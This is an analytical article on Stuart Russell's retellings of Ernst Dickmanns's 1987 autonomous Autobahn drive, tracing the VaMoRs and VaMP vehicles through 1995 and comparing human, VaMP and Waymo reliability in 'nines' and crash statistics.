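# Stuart Russell on Ernst Dickmanns's 1987 Autobahn drive and the slow arrival of self-driving cars

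## What Russell said and what he argues from it

In the mid-1980s Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, and his group fitted a five-ton Mercedes van named VaMoRs with cameras and computers. In 1987 the van drove itself on an Autobahn, a German motorway. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, has returned to that drive several times in interviews and in a book. Russell wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, and a wider public knows him for his warnings about losing control of advanced AI. The lesson he draws from the drive for forecasting is that a machine may perform a task in public decades before anyone can depend on it.

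Lateral control is steering, which keeps a vehicle in its lane or moves it into another. Longitudinal control is the control of speed by throttle and brakes. Ordinary cruise control handles only speed, while a car that drives itself must also steer. In tests on public roads, a safety driver usually sits at the wheel, watches the automated system and takes over when needed. Each takeover is called an intervention. It doesn't necessarily mean that a crash was about to happen, since a cautious person takes over early. A vehicle is driverless only when nobody in it is responsible for driving, so a car can steer, brake and change lanes by itself for hundreds of kilometres and still not be driverless.

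### Four tellings, 2018 to 2020

In *Stuart J. Russell*, a chapter of his book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked Russell how long it would be before someone at a random place in Manhattan could call an Uber, have it arrive with no one in it, and ride it to another random place. Russell began by saying that the "first actual self-driving car, operating on a public road", had come 30 years earlier, when Dickmanns demonstrated a car in Germany that drove on the freeway, changed lanes and overtook other vehicles. He did not give the year. He said the difficulty was trust. A team can run a successful demonstration for a short time, but a safe vehicle has to run "for decades with no significant failures", and people have to be willing to put their children in it. He added that in road tests then under way in California, safety drivers on some projects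 still felt they had to intervene as often as once a mile, though he credited Waymo, Google's self-driving company, with a respectable record.

Russell gave the year 1987 in the December 2018 *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which Fridman recorded as part of an MIT course. They had been discussing AI winters, the periods after a boom when funding and interest in the field decline. Russell said that before the winter of the late 1980s, companies had rushed to adopt expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgment of specialists in tasks such as diagnosis. He said their methods for reasoning under uncertainty were invalid. Developers could fudge the results on small problems, but the systems failed on larger ones. Customers were paying $50,000 to $100,000 for each special workstation the software needed, and many saw no profit. He worried about similar disappointments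 to come, because the newer technology, though not invalid, was "limited in its scope".

Fridman then asked what could prevent another AI winter. Russell replied with a warning he was giving in his talks at the time. He joked that data is not the new oil but "the new snake oil", then said more seriously that the field might see "a kind of very visible failure" in a major application. He thought self-driving cars "would be the flagship". He said the first self-driving car was on the freeway in 1987, "changing lanes, overtaking", and that more than 30 years later prototypes were doing the same on the freeway, which "kind of looks like where we are today". He did not mention Dickmanns or Germany. He then compared a professional taxi driver, whose reliability he put at eight nines (99.999999%), with a vision system that had fewer than two nines. He said people mistakenly think that "because I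 had a successful demo, I'm pretty much done".

Russell put the story into print the following year in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on the control of AI. He wrote that in 1987 Dickmanns demonstrated a self-driving Mercedes van on the autobahn, "capable of staying in lane, following another car, changing lanes, and overtaking". This is the most detailed of the four versions and the only one with a reference. An endnote cites *Autonomous High Speed Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision* (1988), a conference paper by Dickmanns and his colleague Alfred Zapp, as the earliest report of an autonomous vehicle on a public road. The abstract describes a system that tracks the markings at the edge of a well-structured road and guides a vehicle along it at high speed. It doesn't mention other cars, lane changes or overtaking, so the abstract, at least, supports Russell's account of the drive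 but not of those manoeuvres.

Russell judges progress less harshly in the book than on the podcast. There was still no fully autonomous car, he wrote, "but it's getting much closer", and the best test vehicles had covered millions of miles on public roads without serious incident. The passage is also part of a wider complaint about how the public interprets demonstrations. Earlier in the same chapter he discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers saw the match as continuing a trend that had been visible for decades, using a design that Claude Shannon had laid out in 1950, while newspapers treated it as a breakthrough. People who saw only the demonstrations would misjudge when the chess ideas were developed and when self-driving cars would arrive, because the match came long after the ideas behind it and Dickmanns's drive, as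 Russell tells it, came long before a product.

Russell's last and shortest account came in a February 2020 podcast interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute in New York. The host, Alex Woodson, asked how close self-driving cars were and what would have to happen before someone like him could buy one. Russell said many people don't realize that the first freeway demonstration took place in 1987, and that the work since then had gone into "increasing the number of nines". He added, "It's no good being able to demonstrate one successful run." He said Waymo and other leading groups were getting closer to the required reliability, but only in good weather, by day, on well-marked roads. This account doesn't mention Dickmanns, lane changes or overtaking, and it fits Dickmanns's own records better than Russell's other accounts do.

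None of the four versions corrects another. Russell has since kept warning about inflated expectations, using other examples. In Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, a podcast episode released after *Human Compatible*, the host Kurt Andersen asked him whether the current excitement was another bubble. Russell cited the collapse of the 1980s and image classifiers that score well on benchmarks by relying on the background of a picture. Self-driving cars came up only because such a flaw might explain some of their accidents. He later told the Financial Times that investors might all "run for the exits", and again compared the boom with the one before the 1980s winter, according to The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*.

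### The argument in steps

Russell was talking to interviewers for most of this and never set the argument out formally. Put together, his remarks come to this:

1. A car drove itself on a motorway in 1987, changing lanes and overtaking.
2. The prototypes of 2018 did roughly the same.
3. Safe use requires far more reliability than a demonstration can show.
4. People who forecast from demonstrations therefore expect the product too soon.

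Russell thinks that most of the work still lies ahead when a demonstration succeeds. Many writers call the gap between a working prototype and a dependable product the "last mile". Russell does not use the phrase in any of these passages, and it would suit his view badly because it implies that little work remains.

The opening claim about 1987 is partly wrong. Dickmanns's timeline of his group's work, on the website Dyna-Vision, lists a run that summer of more than 20 km, at speeds up to 96 km/h, on "a free stretch of Autobahn". The accompanying film is labelled "no obstacles". The van controlled its own steering and speed, which was new and difficult, but it had no other vehicles to overtake. Dickmanns (2002) later called 1987 "a first milestone" for guiding road vehicles by machine vision, a more modest description than Russell's. The timeline lists lane changes in public traffic under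 October 1994, on a motorway near Paris, in different cars and with a safety driver who approved each manoeuvre.

Russell's point holds even if the demonstration he describes dates from 1994. The wait up to the podcast would then be 24 years instead of 31, which is still a very long time between a public demonstration and a dependable product. But by crediting everything to 1987, Russell leaves out seven years in which the German group went from driving on an empty road to driving on a busy one, and this makes the field's progress look a little slower than it was.

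The comparison with 2018 is looser, and Russell hedged it ("kind of looks like"). It holds for what someone at the roadside would have seen, but less well for Ford's question about an empty car on the streets of Manhattan, because a motorway has no pedestrians or cross-traffic and the cars near Paris had a safety driver. Russell's "where we are today" also refers only to 2018. Waymo began selling robotaxi rides in Phoenix, Arizona, in the same month as the podcast, and in October 2020, eight months after the Carnegie Council interview, it opened a driverless service to the public in part of that area.

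A more basic difficulty follows from Russell's own view that one successful run reveals little about reliability. If that is right, comparing two successful runs thirty years apart reveals little about how much reliability improved in between. A system that fails every few minutes in traffic and one that fails once in ten thousand miles could both give the same demonstration on a good afternoon. The resemblance between 1987 and 2018 therefore cannot count as evidence that little had changed, and Russell does not consistently use it that way. He described the intervening decades to the Carnegie Council as work on the nines of reliability, which is progress that a demonstration would not show.

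Russell's argument depends mostly on his claim about reliability, which is also his best-supported claim. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an analysis of how far automated vehicles would have to drive to be compared statistically with human drivers. Because deaths and injuries are rare per mile, the distance was hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Existing test fleets would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. A drive of 20 km, or even 1,000 km, is a tiny fraction of that distance.

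The analysis concerns proof of safety, however, and a car could be safe for some time before anyone could prove it. Russell moves between actual safety and proof of it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he was talking about how reliable a vision system was, and the shortfall was in the engineering. He told the Carnegie Council that a developer must be able to demonstrate the required number of nines of reliability, which takes evidence. Either problem would explain a long wait after a good demonstration, but the first calls for better perception and planning, and the second for many more miles of driving.

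Russell offers the least evidence for his claim about people. On the podcast he says that "people don't understand" how far there is still to go, but he cites no survey and names no forecaster who reasoned from a demonstration to a date. His closest example is the expert-system boom, when companies bought a technology because of what it could do with small problems. Premature forecasts can have other explanations, and Russell mentions one himself. He told Ford that the major car companies felt they had to be there early or miss a major opportunity. A company in that position has reason to announce an early date whatever its engineers think of the latest demonstration.

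The argument still leaves room for technological forecasting. In 1994 Russell and Norvig charted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and found an almost perfectly straight line. Russell writes that the line, extended forward, reached Kasparov's level in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. That forecast rested on thirty years of measurements of the quantity being forecast. A similar forecast for cars in 1987 would have needed a record of failures per mile in ordinary traffic, and a drive on an empty motorway did not provide even one data point. In 2018, when Ford pressed him for a date, Russell had little more than that to go on, but he estimated about five years, with luck. Ford told him it sounded optimistic.

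## What Dickmanns's vehicles did in 1987, 1994 and 1995

Dickmanns was a control engineer with a background in aerospace, and he treated driving more as a problem of controlling motion than of understanding pictures. At a conference in 1982, before his group had a road vehicle, it showed an electric cart that used a camera and half a dozen 8-bit microprocessors to keep a rod balanced upright. The group applied the same method to VaMoRs and later, with faster computers, to VaMP, a Mercedes saloon it tested near Paris in 1994 and on a long trip to Denmark in 1995.

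### How VaMoRs drove

In the 1980s most computer vision programs needed many seconds, sometimes minutes, to analyse a single picture, according to Dickmanns, in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, a review of his group's work. A vehicle guided that way has to crawl, or stop to take each picture. Dickmanns made speed a fixed requirement instead. The system had to handle about ten pictures a second, and it could ignore as much of each picture as necessary to keep up. The van's first computers completed a cycle every 80 milliseconds, roughly like this:

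1. From its current estimates of the road and of the van's motion, the program predicted where the van would be one cycle later, and where the edges of the lane should then appear in the picture.
2. It read small windows of 32 by 32 pixels around those places and discarded the rest of the picture.
3. Inside each window it searched for an edge, a line along which the brightness changes sharply, such as the border between a white marking and dark asphalt.
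4. It compared the position of each edge with the predicted position and used the difference, the prediction error, to correct its estimates.
5. It set the steering, throttle and brakes from the corrected estimates and began again.

The prediction needs a description of the road, and the group found one with very few numbers in it. Curvature is one divided by the radius of a bend, so it is zero on a straight road and 0.001 per metre on a bend with a radius of one kilometre. German engineers build high-speed roads from clothoids, curves whose curvature changes at a steady rate with distance. The curvature at a distance *l* ahead of the van is then

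C(*l*) = C₀ + C₁*l*

where C₀ is the curvature at the van and C₁ is the rate at which it changes. In a gentle bend, the road has shifted sideways by about C₀*l*²/2 + C₁*l*³/6 at that distance. With a steady radius of one kilometre, the lane 30 metres ahead lies about 45 centimetres to the side of the line straight ahead. Once the program also has the van's position and direction in the lane, it can calculate where the lane's edges should fall in the camera picture.

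These two numbers are enough on a flat road because staying in lane does not require knowing where the road is on a map. At a speed *V*, the curvature under the van changes by C₁*V* each second, so the description of the road's shape also gives an equation for how the curvature will change as the van moves. A page on Dickmanns's website, *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, credits this description and the repeated correction of estimates for the van's high speed on so little computing power.

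The correction in step 4 is a form of Kalman filtering, a standard technique in control engineering for estimating something from noisy measurements. In outline,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measured edge position − predicted edge position)

The gain K determines how far an unexpected measurement shifts the estimate. It is large when the measurement is more trustworthy than the prediction, and small when the measurement is noisy. Zapp's doctoral thesis on the van, *Automatische Straßenfahrzeugführung durch Rechnersehen* (1988), describes two such estimators working together, one for the shape of the road and one for the van's position and motion relative to it. Dickmanns called the method the 4-D approach because it estimates real objects in three-dimensional space and time rather than patterns in a flat picture.

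The group's first image processor could read up to six windows at a time, totaling 6,144 pixels, or about a tenth of even a small 240-by-240 picture. The computer also did not need to store old pictures, because its current estimates already contained the information it had extracted from them. VaMoRs could therefore run on about a dozen 16-bit Intel microprocessors of the kind used in personal computers.

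Working quickly also made each step easier. At 108 km/h and ten pictures a second, a vehicle moves three metres between pictures, so a piece of road appears about eight times as its distance shrinks from 30 metres to five. Because little changes from one picture to the next, the predictions are good, so the program has to search only a small area. However, a program that reads only the places where it expects lane edges gets little information about anything else on the road.

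That drawback mattered least on a motorway. Dickmanns chose the Autobahn because its rules and construction standards make it visually simple. It has no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights, and its bends follow known formulas. The high speed was much less of a problem for him than the clutter of a village street would have been. In *Computer Vision in Road Vehicles*, a conference paper written before the motorway tests, Dickmanns (1986) proposed automating roads in the reverse order of their development, starting with motorways and leaving rural tracks until last.

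### 1987: an unopened motorway

The group bought the van in 1984 and began testing it the following year. In December 1986 VaMoRs drove for Daimler-Benz on a skidpan in Stuttgart. It accelerated to 36 km/h along a straight line, slowed to about 25 km/h and circled, following the border between concrete and cobblestones. The computer controlled both steering and speed.

By luck, the director of the motorway authority for southern Bavaria heard about the project and told the group about a new stretch of motorway near Dingolfing, north-east of Munich. Builders had finished the surface but not the bridge work, so the road was still closed to the public. Some lane markings were also missing. Zapp and his co-workers tested there in the spring and summer of 1987 and gradually raised the speed to 96 km/h, the limit of the van's engine. Dickmanns estimates that this was about ten times as fast as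 any other vehicle then guided by machine vision.

The drives also changed the plans for Prometheus, a research programme on road traffic that Daimler-Benz and other European carmakers were preparing. Daimler-Benz had proposed steering cars by the magnetic fields of cables buried in the road. Dickmanns objected that this would tie cars to a track, like trains. He argued that cameras could also detect obstacles and would need no new infrastructure. The results from VaMoRs, along with American work on vision, persuaded the partners to try cameras. More than a dozen manufacturers and about five times as many universities took part over the next seven years. Senior managers did not accept autonomous driving as an official goal until 1991.

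### From obstacles to traffic, 1988 to 1994

On an empty motorway, the van only had to find the road. The group then extended its vision system to handle other objects, one at a time. In 1988, on a Daimler-Benz test track at Rastatt, a bus with the system stopped from 40 km/h in front of an obstacle the size of a garbage can. At a Prometheus demonstration near Turin in 1991, a Daimler-Benz van named VITA followed another car at up to 60 km/h and stopped when it did.

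VaMoRs entered ordinary public traffic in 1992. The van had military number plates and so needed no civilian permit, Dickmanns explains in the second part of *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*. The officer responsible for licensing had followed the work for six years before he agreed, and he valued having a safety crew always on board. Dickmanns calls VaMoRs the first vehicle with permission for such tests on any kind of public road. Another vehicle was driving in traffic at about the same time. *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns's 1997 survey, cites 1992 work by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, whose neural networks steered a vehicle in normal freeway traffic while a person controlled the speed.

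For the final Prometheus demonstration in October 1994, the German partners used two second-hand Mercedes 500 SEL saloons, the university's VaMP and its twin, Daimler-Benz's VITA-2. VaMP had two cameras facing forward, two facing back, and about 60 transputers, microprocessors designed to work together in a network. It could track up to five vehicles ahead and five behind, within about 100 metres. The cars carried guests in three-lane traffic on the Autoroute 1 near Charles de Gaulle airport, at up to 130 km/h, the French speed limit.

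In one filmed manoeuvre, the computer requested lane changes and carried them out once the safety driver approved. VaMP was following a bus in the right-hand lane when the computer detected that the next lane was free and requested a change. The driver checked the road and agreed by setting the indicator. As VaMP moved out and accelerated, the bus unexpectedly moved out too, so the computer eased off the throttle, finished the lane change and followed the bus in the middle lane. It then found the left-hand lane free and requested another change. The driver approved, and VaMP accelerated past the bus. When the rear cameras showed the bus far enough behind, VaMP moved back to the right, again with the driver's approval.

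The overtaking took place in real traffic and involved an unplanned complication. The computer chose and carried out each manoeuvre, but a person checked every decision before the car acted on it. The demonstration therefore does not show how often the computer would have moved into an occupied lane without that check. Dickmanns also says that such manoeuvres worked only in favourable light and surroundings. The program detected other vehicles mainly by the dark area underneath them, an inventive method that depends heavily on lighting.

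The distance driven around Paris is less certain than the manoeuvres. In his later review Dickmanns puts it at far more than 1,000 km for the whole effort, but in 2002 he wrote of "thousands of kilometers" during the final demonstration. The lower figure is safer to quote.

### 1995: Munich to Odense

The next long drive was partly a response to an American one. Earlier in 1995, a Carnegie Mellon team had crossed the United States to San Diego on a tour called "No Hands Across America". *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a survey, reports that the computer did 98% of the steering and that people controlled the speed throughout. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's website, says the trip was more than 5,000 km long.

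Dickmanns's group wanted statistics from a long drive with both steering and speed automated. In November 1995 it took VaMP, now with faster processors, from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark. The system drove more than 1,600 km, about 95% of the distance on which the group tried to use it. It drove more than 100 km without interruption five times, and its longest stretch was just under 160 km. It rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the centre of the lane. Carnegie Mellon's 98% is higher but covers only steering. A person controlled the speed there and had to watch the vehicle in front all the time, a job that VaMP's computer also did.

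Unlike the version used near Paris, the new version of VaMP's system did not use the rear cameras, so the computer could not tell whether a faster car was approaching from behind. The safety driver had to decide when to change lanes and set the indicator, and the car then steered itself into the other lane. It changed lanes this way more than 400 times.

Roadworks caused many of the interruptions. Germany marks temporary lanes in yellow and leaves the old white lines in place, and the two look the same in black-and-white images. The system failed, and would fail again after an automatic restart, so the safety driver drove until the roadworks ended. Cars that cut in closely after overtaking also caused trouble, because the cameras picked them up late and the program needed time to reach a stable estimate of their distance.

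VaMP came close to 180 km/h on a quiet stretch in northern Germany, although *Achievements with test vehicle VaMP 1994*, another page on the same website, gives 175. The safety driver chose the speed and was responsible for spotting distant obstacles. The cameras had a range of about 100 metres, but a car travelling at 180 km/h needs more than 150 metres to stop, even when braking hard at 8 m/s². At that speed the computer could keep the car in its lane, but it could not have stopped for a stationary obstacle that it detected at the limit of its view.

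Popular accounts of the trip give more exact numbers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, gives 1,678 km of automated driving, with up to 158 km between interventions, on his web page *Prof. Schmidhuber's highlights of robot car history*. Others give 1,758 km. The published summary closest in time to the trip, the abstract of *Results on visual road recognition for road vehicle guidance* (Behringer and Maurer, 1996), gives only "more than 1600 km", and Dickmanns's 1997 survey gives about 1,600. The total covers both directions, since the abstract describes a trip to Odense "and back", and Munich and Odense are only about 800 km apart in a straight line.

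The exact numbers are still plausible. A longest stretch of 158 km agrees with Dickmanns's "close to 160", and 1,678 km is 95.4% of 1,758 km, so 1,758 km is probably the distance the group tried to automate and 1,678 km the distance the system managed.

Another figure in circulation, an average of 9 km between human interventions, is more doubtful. In some accounts, 9 km is the average distance between system resets, more than half of which were automatic. If so, the average distance between human interventions was more than 18 km. Neither average describes a typical stretch of the trip well, because the failures clustered at roadworks and five long stretches made up nearly a third of the automated distance.

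### Russell's account, part by part

Russell is right that Dickmanns's vehicle drove itself on the Autobahn in 1987, as long as "self-driving" does not have to mean "driverless". Even after the Odense trip, Maurer, Behringer and colleagues in Dickmanns's group described VaMP's equipment more modestly, as "an intelligent cruise control system", in *A compact vision system for road vehicle guidance* (1996).

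Whether the drive was a "first" depends on which of Russell's versions is used. In 1977 a Japanese research car guided itself with cameras and on-board electronics. Dickmanns says it followed guide rails beside its path for a short distance at about 10 km/h, while Schmidhuber says it drove up to 50 metres at up to 30 km/h. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA funded an eight-ton Autonomous Land Vehicle that had its first road tests in 1986. It moved slowly enough for the safety staff to follow on foot, ready to press a stop button on the outside. Carnegie Mellon also had a slow-moving van.

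VaMoRs was therefore not the first vehicle to drive itself by camera. It was very probably the first to do so on a motorway, or at near motorway speed, which is close to what Russell told the Carnegie Council. Dickmanns has a stake in the question and Schmidhuber openly admires him, but both include the Japanese car in their histories and neither lists an earlier motorway drive.

The road was about to open to the public but had not yet done so when VaMoRs drove on it in 1987, though Russell called it a "public road" to Ford. VaMoRs first drove in public traffic five years later. *Human Compatible* also lists "following another car" among the achievements of 1987, but the group first demonstrated that publicly near Turin in 1991.

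Russell's claim about lane changes has more support than the film of an empty motorway suggests. *Road vehicle guidance*, also on Dickmanns's website, dates lane changes "on a free road" to 1987, and Zapp's 1988 thesis includes them among the van's abilities. But changing lanes on an empty road requires only steering. The hard part in traffic is judging whether the next lane is free, and the same web page dates the first autonomous decisions of that kind to 1994.

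Overtaking is the only part that is entirely wrong for 1987. It requires following a slower vehicle, checking the next lane ahead and behind, moving out, passing and moving back. Dickmanns's cars did all of that near Paris in 1994.

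## How far a demonstration is from a safe driver

Russell gets his figure of eight nines for a taxi driver by considering one who works eight hours a day for ten years. At 28,800 seconds a day with no days off, that is about 105 million seconds, which he rounds to 100 million. The driver could make a disastrous mistake in any of those seconds. If a good driver makes at most one, the failure rate is at most one in 100 million, which is eight nines of reliability.

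The number of nines is the negative base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so it doesn't have to be a whole number. A success rate of 98% is 1.7 nines, and each extra nine means a tenth as many failures.

Russell told the Carnegie Council that six nines (99.9999%) sounds impressive, but at that level "you're still going to die about once a month". His arithmetic is right, since one failure in a million seconds is one in 278 hours, or 35 eight-hour days. The published transcript has 99.999999%, which is eight nines, but the monthly death shows that he meant six. He thought the public would want a machine "10 times as reliable as a professional human driver", which is nine nines, or one failure in 95 years of eight-hour days.

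A number of nines means little without a unit. Russell's taxi driver has eight nines of reliability per second, 6.2 per minute and 4.4 per hour, all for the same career. Comparing a driver with a machine therefore requires the same kind of failure and the same unit for both, but Russell's best-known comparison uses different kinds of failure and different units.

### A missed car and a crash

Russell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the vision system in his comparison, which detects 98.3% of vehicles, had "another seven orders of magnitude to go", meaning seven factors of ten. The system misses 1.7% of vehicles, which gives it 1.8 nines, so by his own figures it is 6.2 orders of magnitude short of eight nines. That is a factor of 1.7 million, rather than the ten million that seven orders would be. He had described 1.8 as "one in a bit" and seems to have subtracted one from eight.

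The difference in units matters much more than the rounding. The 98.3% is a share of vehicles, while the eight nines are a share of seconds without a serious mistake. A missed vehicle leads to a crash only if it is in the way, the program keeps missing it until it is too late, and nobody else avoids the collision.

Russell does not say whether the 98.3% applies to a single image. If it does, the program gets more chances. Suppose that it processes ten images a second, as Dickmanns's system did, and that each miss is independent of the last. The chance of missing the same vehicle five times in a row is then

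0.017⁵ ≈ 0.0000000014

which is 8.8 nines per vehicle after half a second.

Real errors are not independent, because whatever hides a vehicle in one image usually hides it in the next. Russell knew this from his group's work at Berkeley in the 1990s, when it gave members of Congress rides in self-driving cars on a freeway. In simulations with perfect perception, the group's software could drive safely for a long time even when other cars misbehaved. But the group could not detect and track real vehicles reliably enough, especially at night and in rain.

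A small share of persistent errors is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose that one vehicle in a thousand is of a kind the program never recognises, perhaps an overturned lorry, and that the other misses are independent. The program then misses about one vehicle in a thousand whether it has five images or 500, so it stays at three nines. If every miss persisted, it would stay at 1.8 nines. The same detection rate in single images is therefore compatible with anything from 1.8 to 8.8 nines per vehicle, depending on how the errors are related. Russell's figure of seven orders of magnitude has no firm basis, but his broader worry about unusual situations is sound, because more images do not correct the errors they cause.

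### How safe human drivers are

Official crash statistics are a better test of the eight nines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, counted 36,297 fatal crashes in 2024, according to its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). It estimated that another 1,676,700 crashes caused injuries but no deaths, and that police reported 6.18 million crashes of all kinds. Americans drove 3,294 billion miles that year.

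Converting miles to seconds requires an average speed, assumed here to be 30 mph, or 120 seconds per mile. At that speed, American drivers had one fatal crash for every 10.9 billion seconds of driving, which is ten nines. They had one injury crash for every 236 million seconds, or 8.4 nines, and one police-reported crash for every 64 million, or 7.8 nines. At 60 mph, each number of nines would be 0.3 lower.

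Deaths have become rarer since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025. The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is an estimated 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At 30 mph, that rate still amounts to about ten nines of reliability per second of driving.

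The accuracy of Russell's estimate therefore depends on what he meant by a mistake. On the podcast he spoke of a "fatal mistake", and eight nines is about a hundred times too low for deaths. The estimate is close for injuries, and he used the words "serious accident" when speaking to the Carnegie Council. It is even closer for an individual driver, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting each one separately lowers the figure for injury crashes to about 8.1 nines.

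These are averages for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, but Russell was describing a good professional. Nobody can check his description of professionals directly. Waymo, which would have liked to compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers, says no public data cover both those drivers' crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

### VaMP and Waymo on one scale

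VaMP's longest stretch without an intervention on the 1995 trip to Denmark was about 160 km. At an assumed 120 km/h, that took 4,800 seconds, so one failure at the end of it would give 3.7 nines. This is the most favorable figure available because it uses the longest stretch of the trip. The average distance between interventions was perhaps 18 km, which would give 2.7 nines.

Waymo's record is much longer. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, Waymo's rate was 0.01, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

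| Record | Failure counted | Seconds of driving per failure | Nines per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaMP, longest stretch, 1995 | Intervention | 4,800 | 3.7 |
| Russell's taxi driver | Serious mistake | 100 million | 8.0 |
| US drivers, 2024 | Injury crash | 236 million | 8.4 |
| US drivers, 2024 | Fatal crash | 10.9 billion | 10.0 |
| Human drivers on comparable streets | Injury crash | 32 million | 7.5 |
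| Waymo | Injury crash | 179 million | 8.3 |
| Human drivers on comparable streets | Serious or fatal crash | 570 million | 8.8 |
| Waymo | Serious or fatal crash | About 11 billion | About 10 |

All rows for US drivers, comparable streets and Waymo assume 30 mph.

The table's two rows count different things, so Waymo's slightly higher injury rate doesn't show that it does worse than the average American driver. NHTSA's row counts crashes, while Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash. Waymo also adjusts the human rate upwards because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Together these changes would raise the national rate from about 0.5 to 1.35 per million miles. Most of the remaining difference between that and Waymo's human rate probably comes from the streets. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive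 most, and dense areas have more crashes, with a human rate of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco alone.

VaMP's figure counts interventions and Waymo's counts crashes, so the difference of 4.6 nines between them also does not measure how much cars improved. Some of VaMP's interventions may have prevented a collision, while others only got the car through roadworks. If one in a hundred had prevented an injury, VaMP's figure would rise by two nines. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) describes how modern developers estimate that share by reconstructing what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Without such an analysis, nobody can convert VaMP's interventions into crashes. VaMP also drove mostly on motorways, while Waymo's figures cover only surface streets.

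Waymo collected and analysed its own data, but it must report these crashes to NHTSA and publishes the files so that others can repeat the calculation. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, the fourth city studied, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo's own Austin figures, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and a more serious kind of crash.

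The cars also work under favourable conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow. A car in difficulty can ask a remote worker for information. Within those limits, Waymo is five to six times as safe as the average driver for injury crashes and roughly twenty times as safe for serious ones. Russell asked for ten times the reliability of a good professional driver, and nobody knows whether Waymo has reached that.

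### How many miles it takes to know

A flawless drive could always be due to luck. In a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock worked out how long a drive has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Schneier quoted their analysis in the recent debate about Waymo.

Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below F, a tester needs enough miles for that chance to fall to 5%:

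(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

When F is small, the solution is very nearly

*n* = 3/F

The rule uses three because 5% is one in twenty and the natural logarithm of 20 is roughly three. It also works for seconds. If VaMoRs had driven its 20 km in 1987 at a constant 96 km/h, the run would have taken 750 seconds. A perfect run of that length shows, with 95% confidence, only that the van failed less than once every 250 seconds, or about four minutes. Russell's taxi driver doesn't quite pass either. Ten years without a serious mistake establish about 7.5 nines, because a driver who averages one such mistake per decade still has a 37% chance of making none in a given decade.

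Kalra and Paddock used US figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they match the death rate, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. For the injury rate, they would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years for the death-rate test and two months for the injury-rate test. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of their study.

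Those figures are minimums that assume the car never fails. One death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that showing a car's death rate to be 20% lower than that of human drivers would take 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

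Larger improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate, but RAND's formula is unreliable for very large ones. For an 80% reduction in deaths, the formula that gave 5 billion miles gives about 78 million, fewer than the 275 million required of a car that never kills anyone. The formula relies on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of deaths is close to zero. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's study and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo for using this approximation, and proposes a method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes.

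Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Its rate implies about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate is probably between 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles, far below the human rate of 3.77. Even for serious crashes, the difference is too large to be luck, since Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had 57 or 58.

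Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of death rates, and it does not report deaths separately. If nobody had died in any of its crashes, then by the rule above, 271.3 million miles would be enough to show a death rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is lower than the national rate for 2024 and about equal to the rate for 2025, but it would take 294 million miles to match the rate for the first half of 2026. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough benchmark for Waymo.

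These calculations all assume that the car stays the same while it accumulates miles. Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, and a new version could be better or worse than the average. A reliability researcher makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, but also thinks that RAND's approach leaves out useful evidence, such as the many precautions developers take before a car reaches the road. The researcher would start with the confidence those precautions provide and ask how much each safe mile adds to it. In the same discussion, Phil Koopman, who wrote *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, objects to judging safety by an overall rate. A car can have fewer crashes in total while driving negligently in some situations or moving risk from one group of people to another.

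### Whether each nine costs the same

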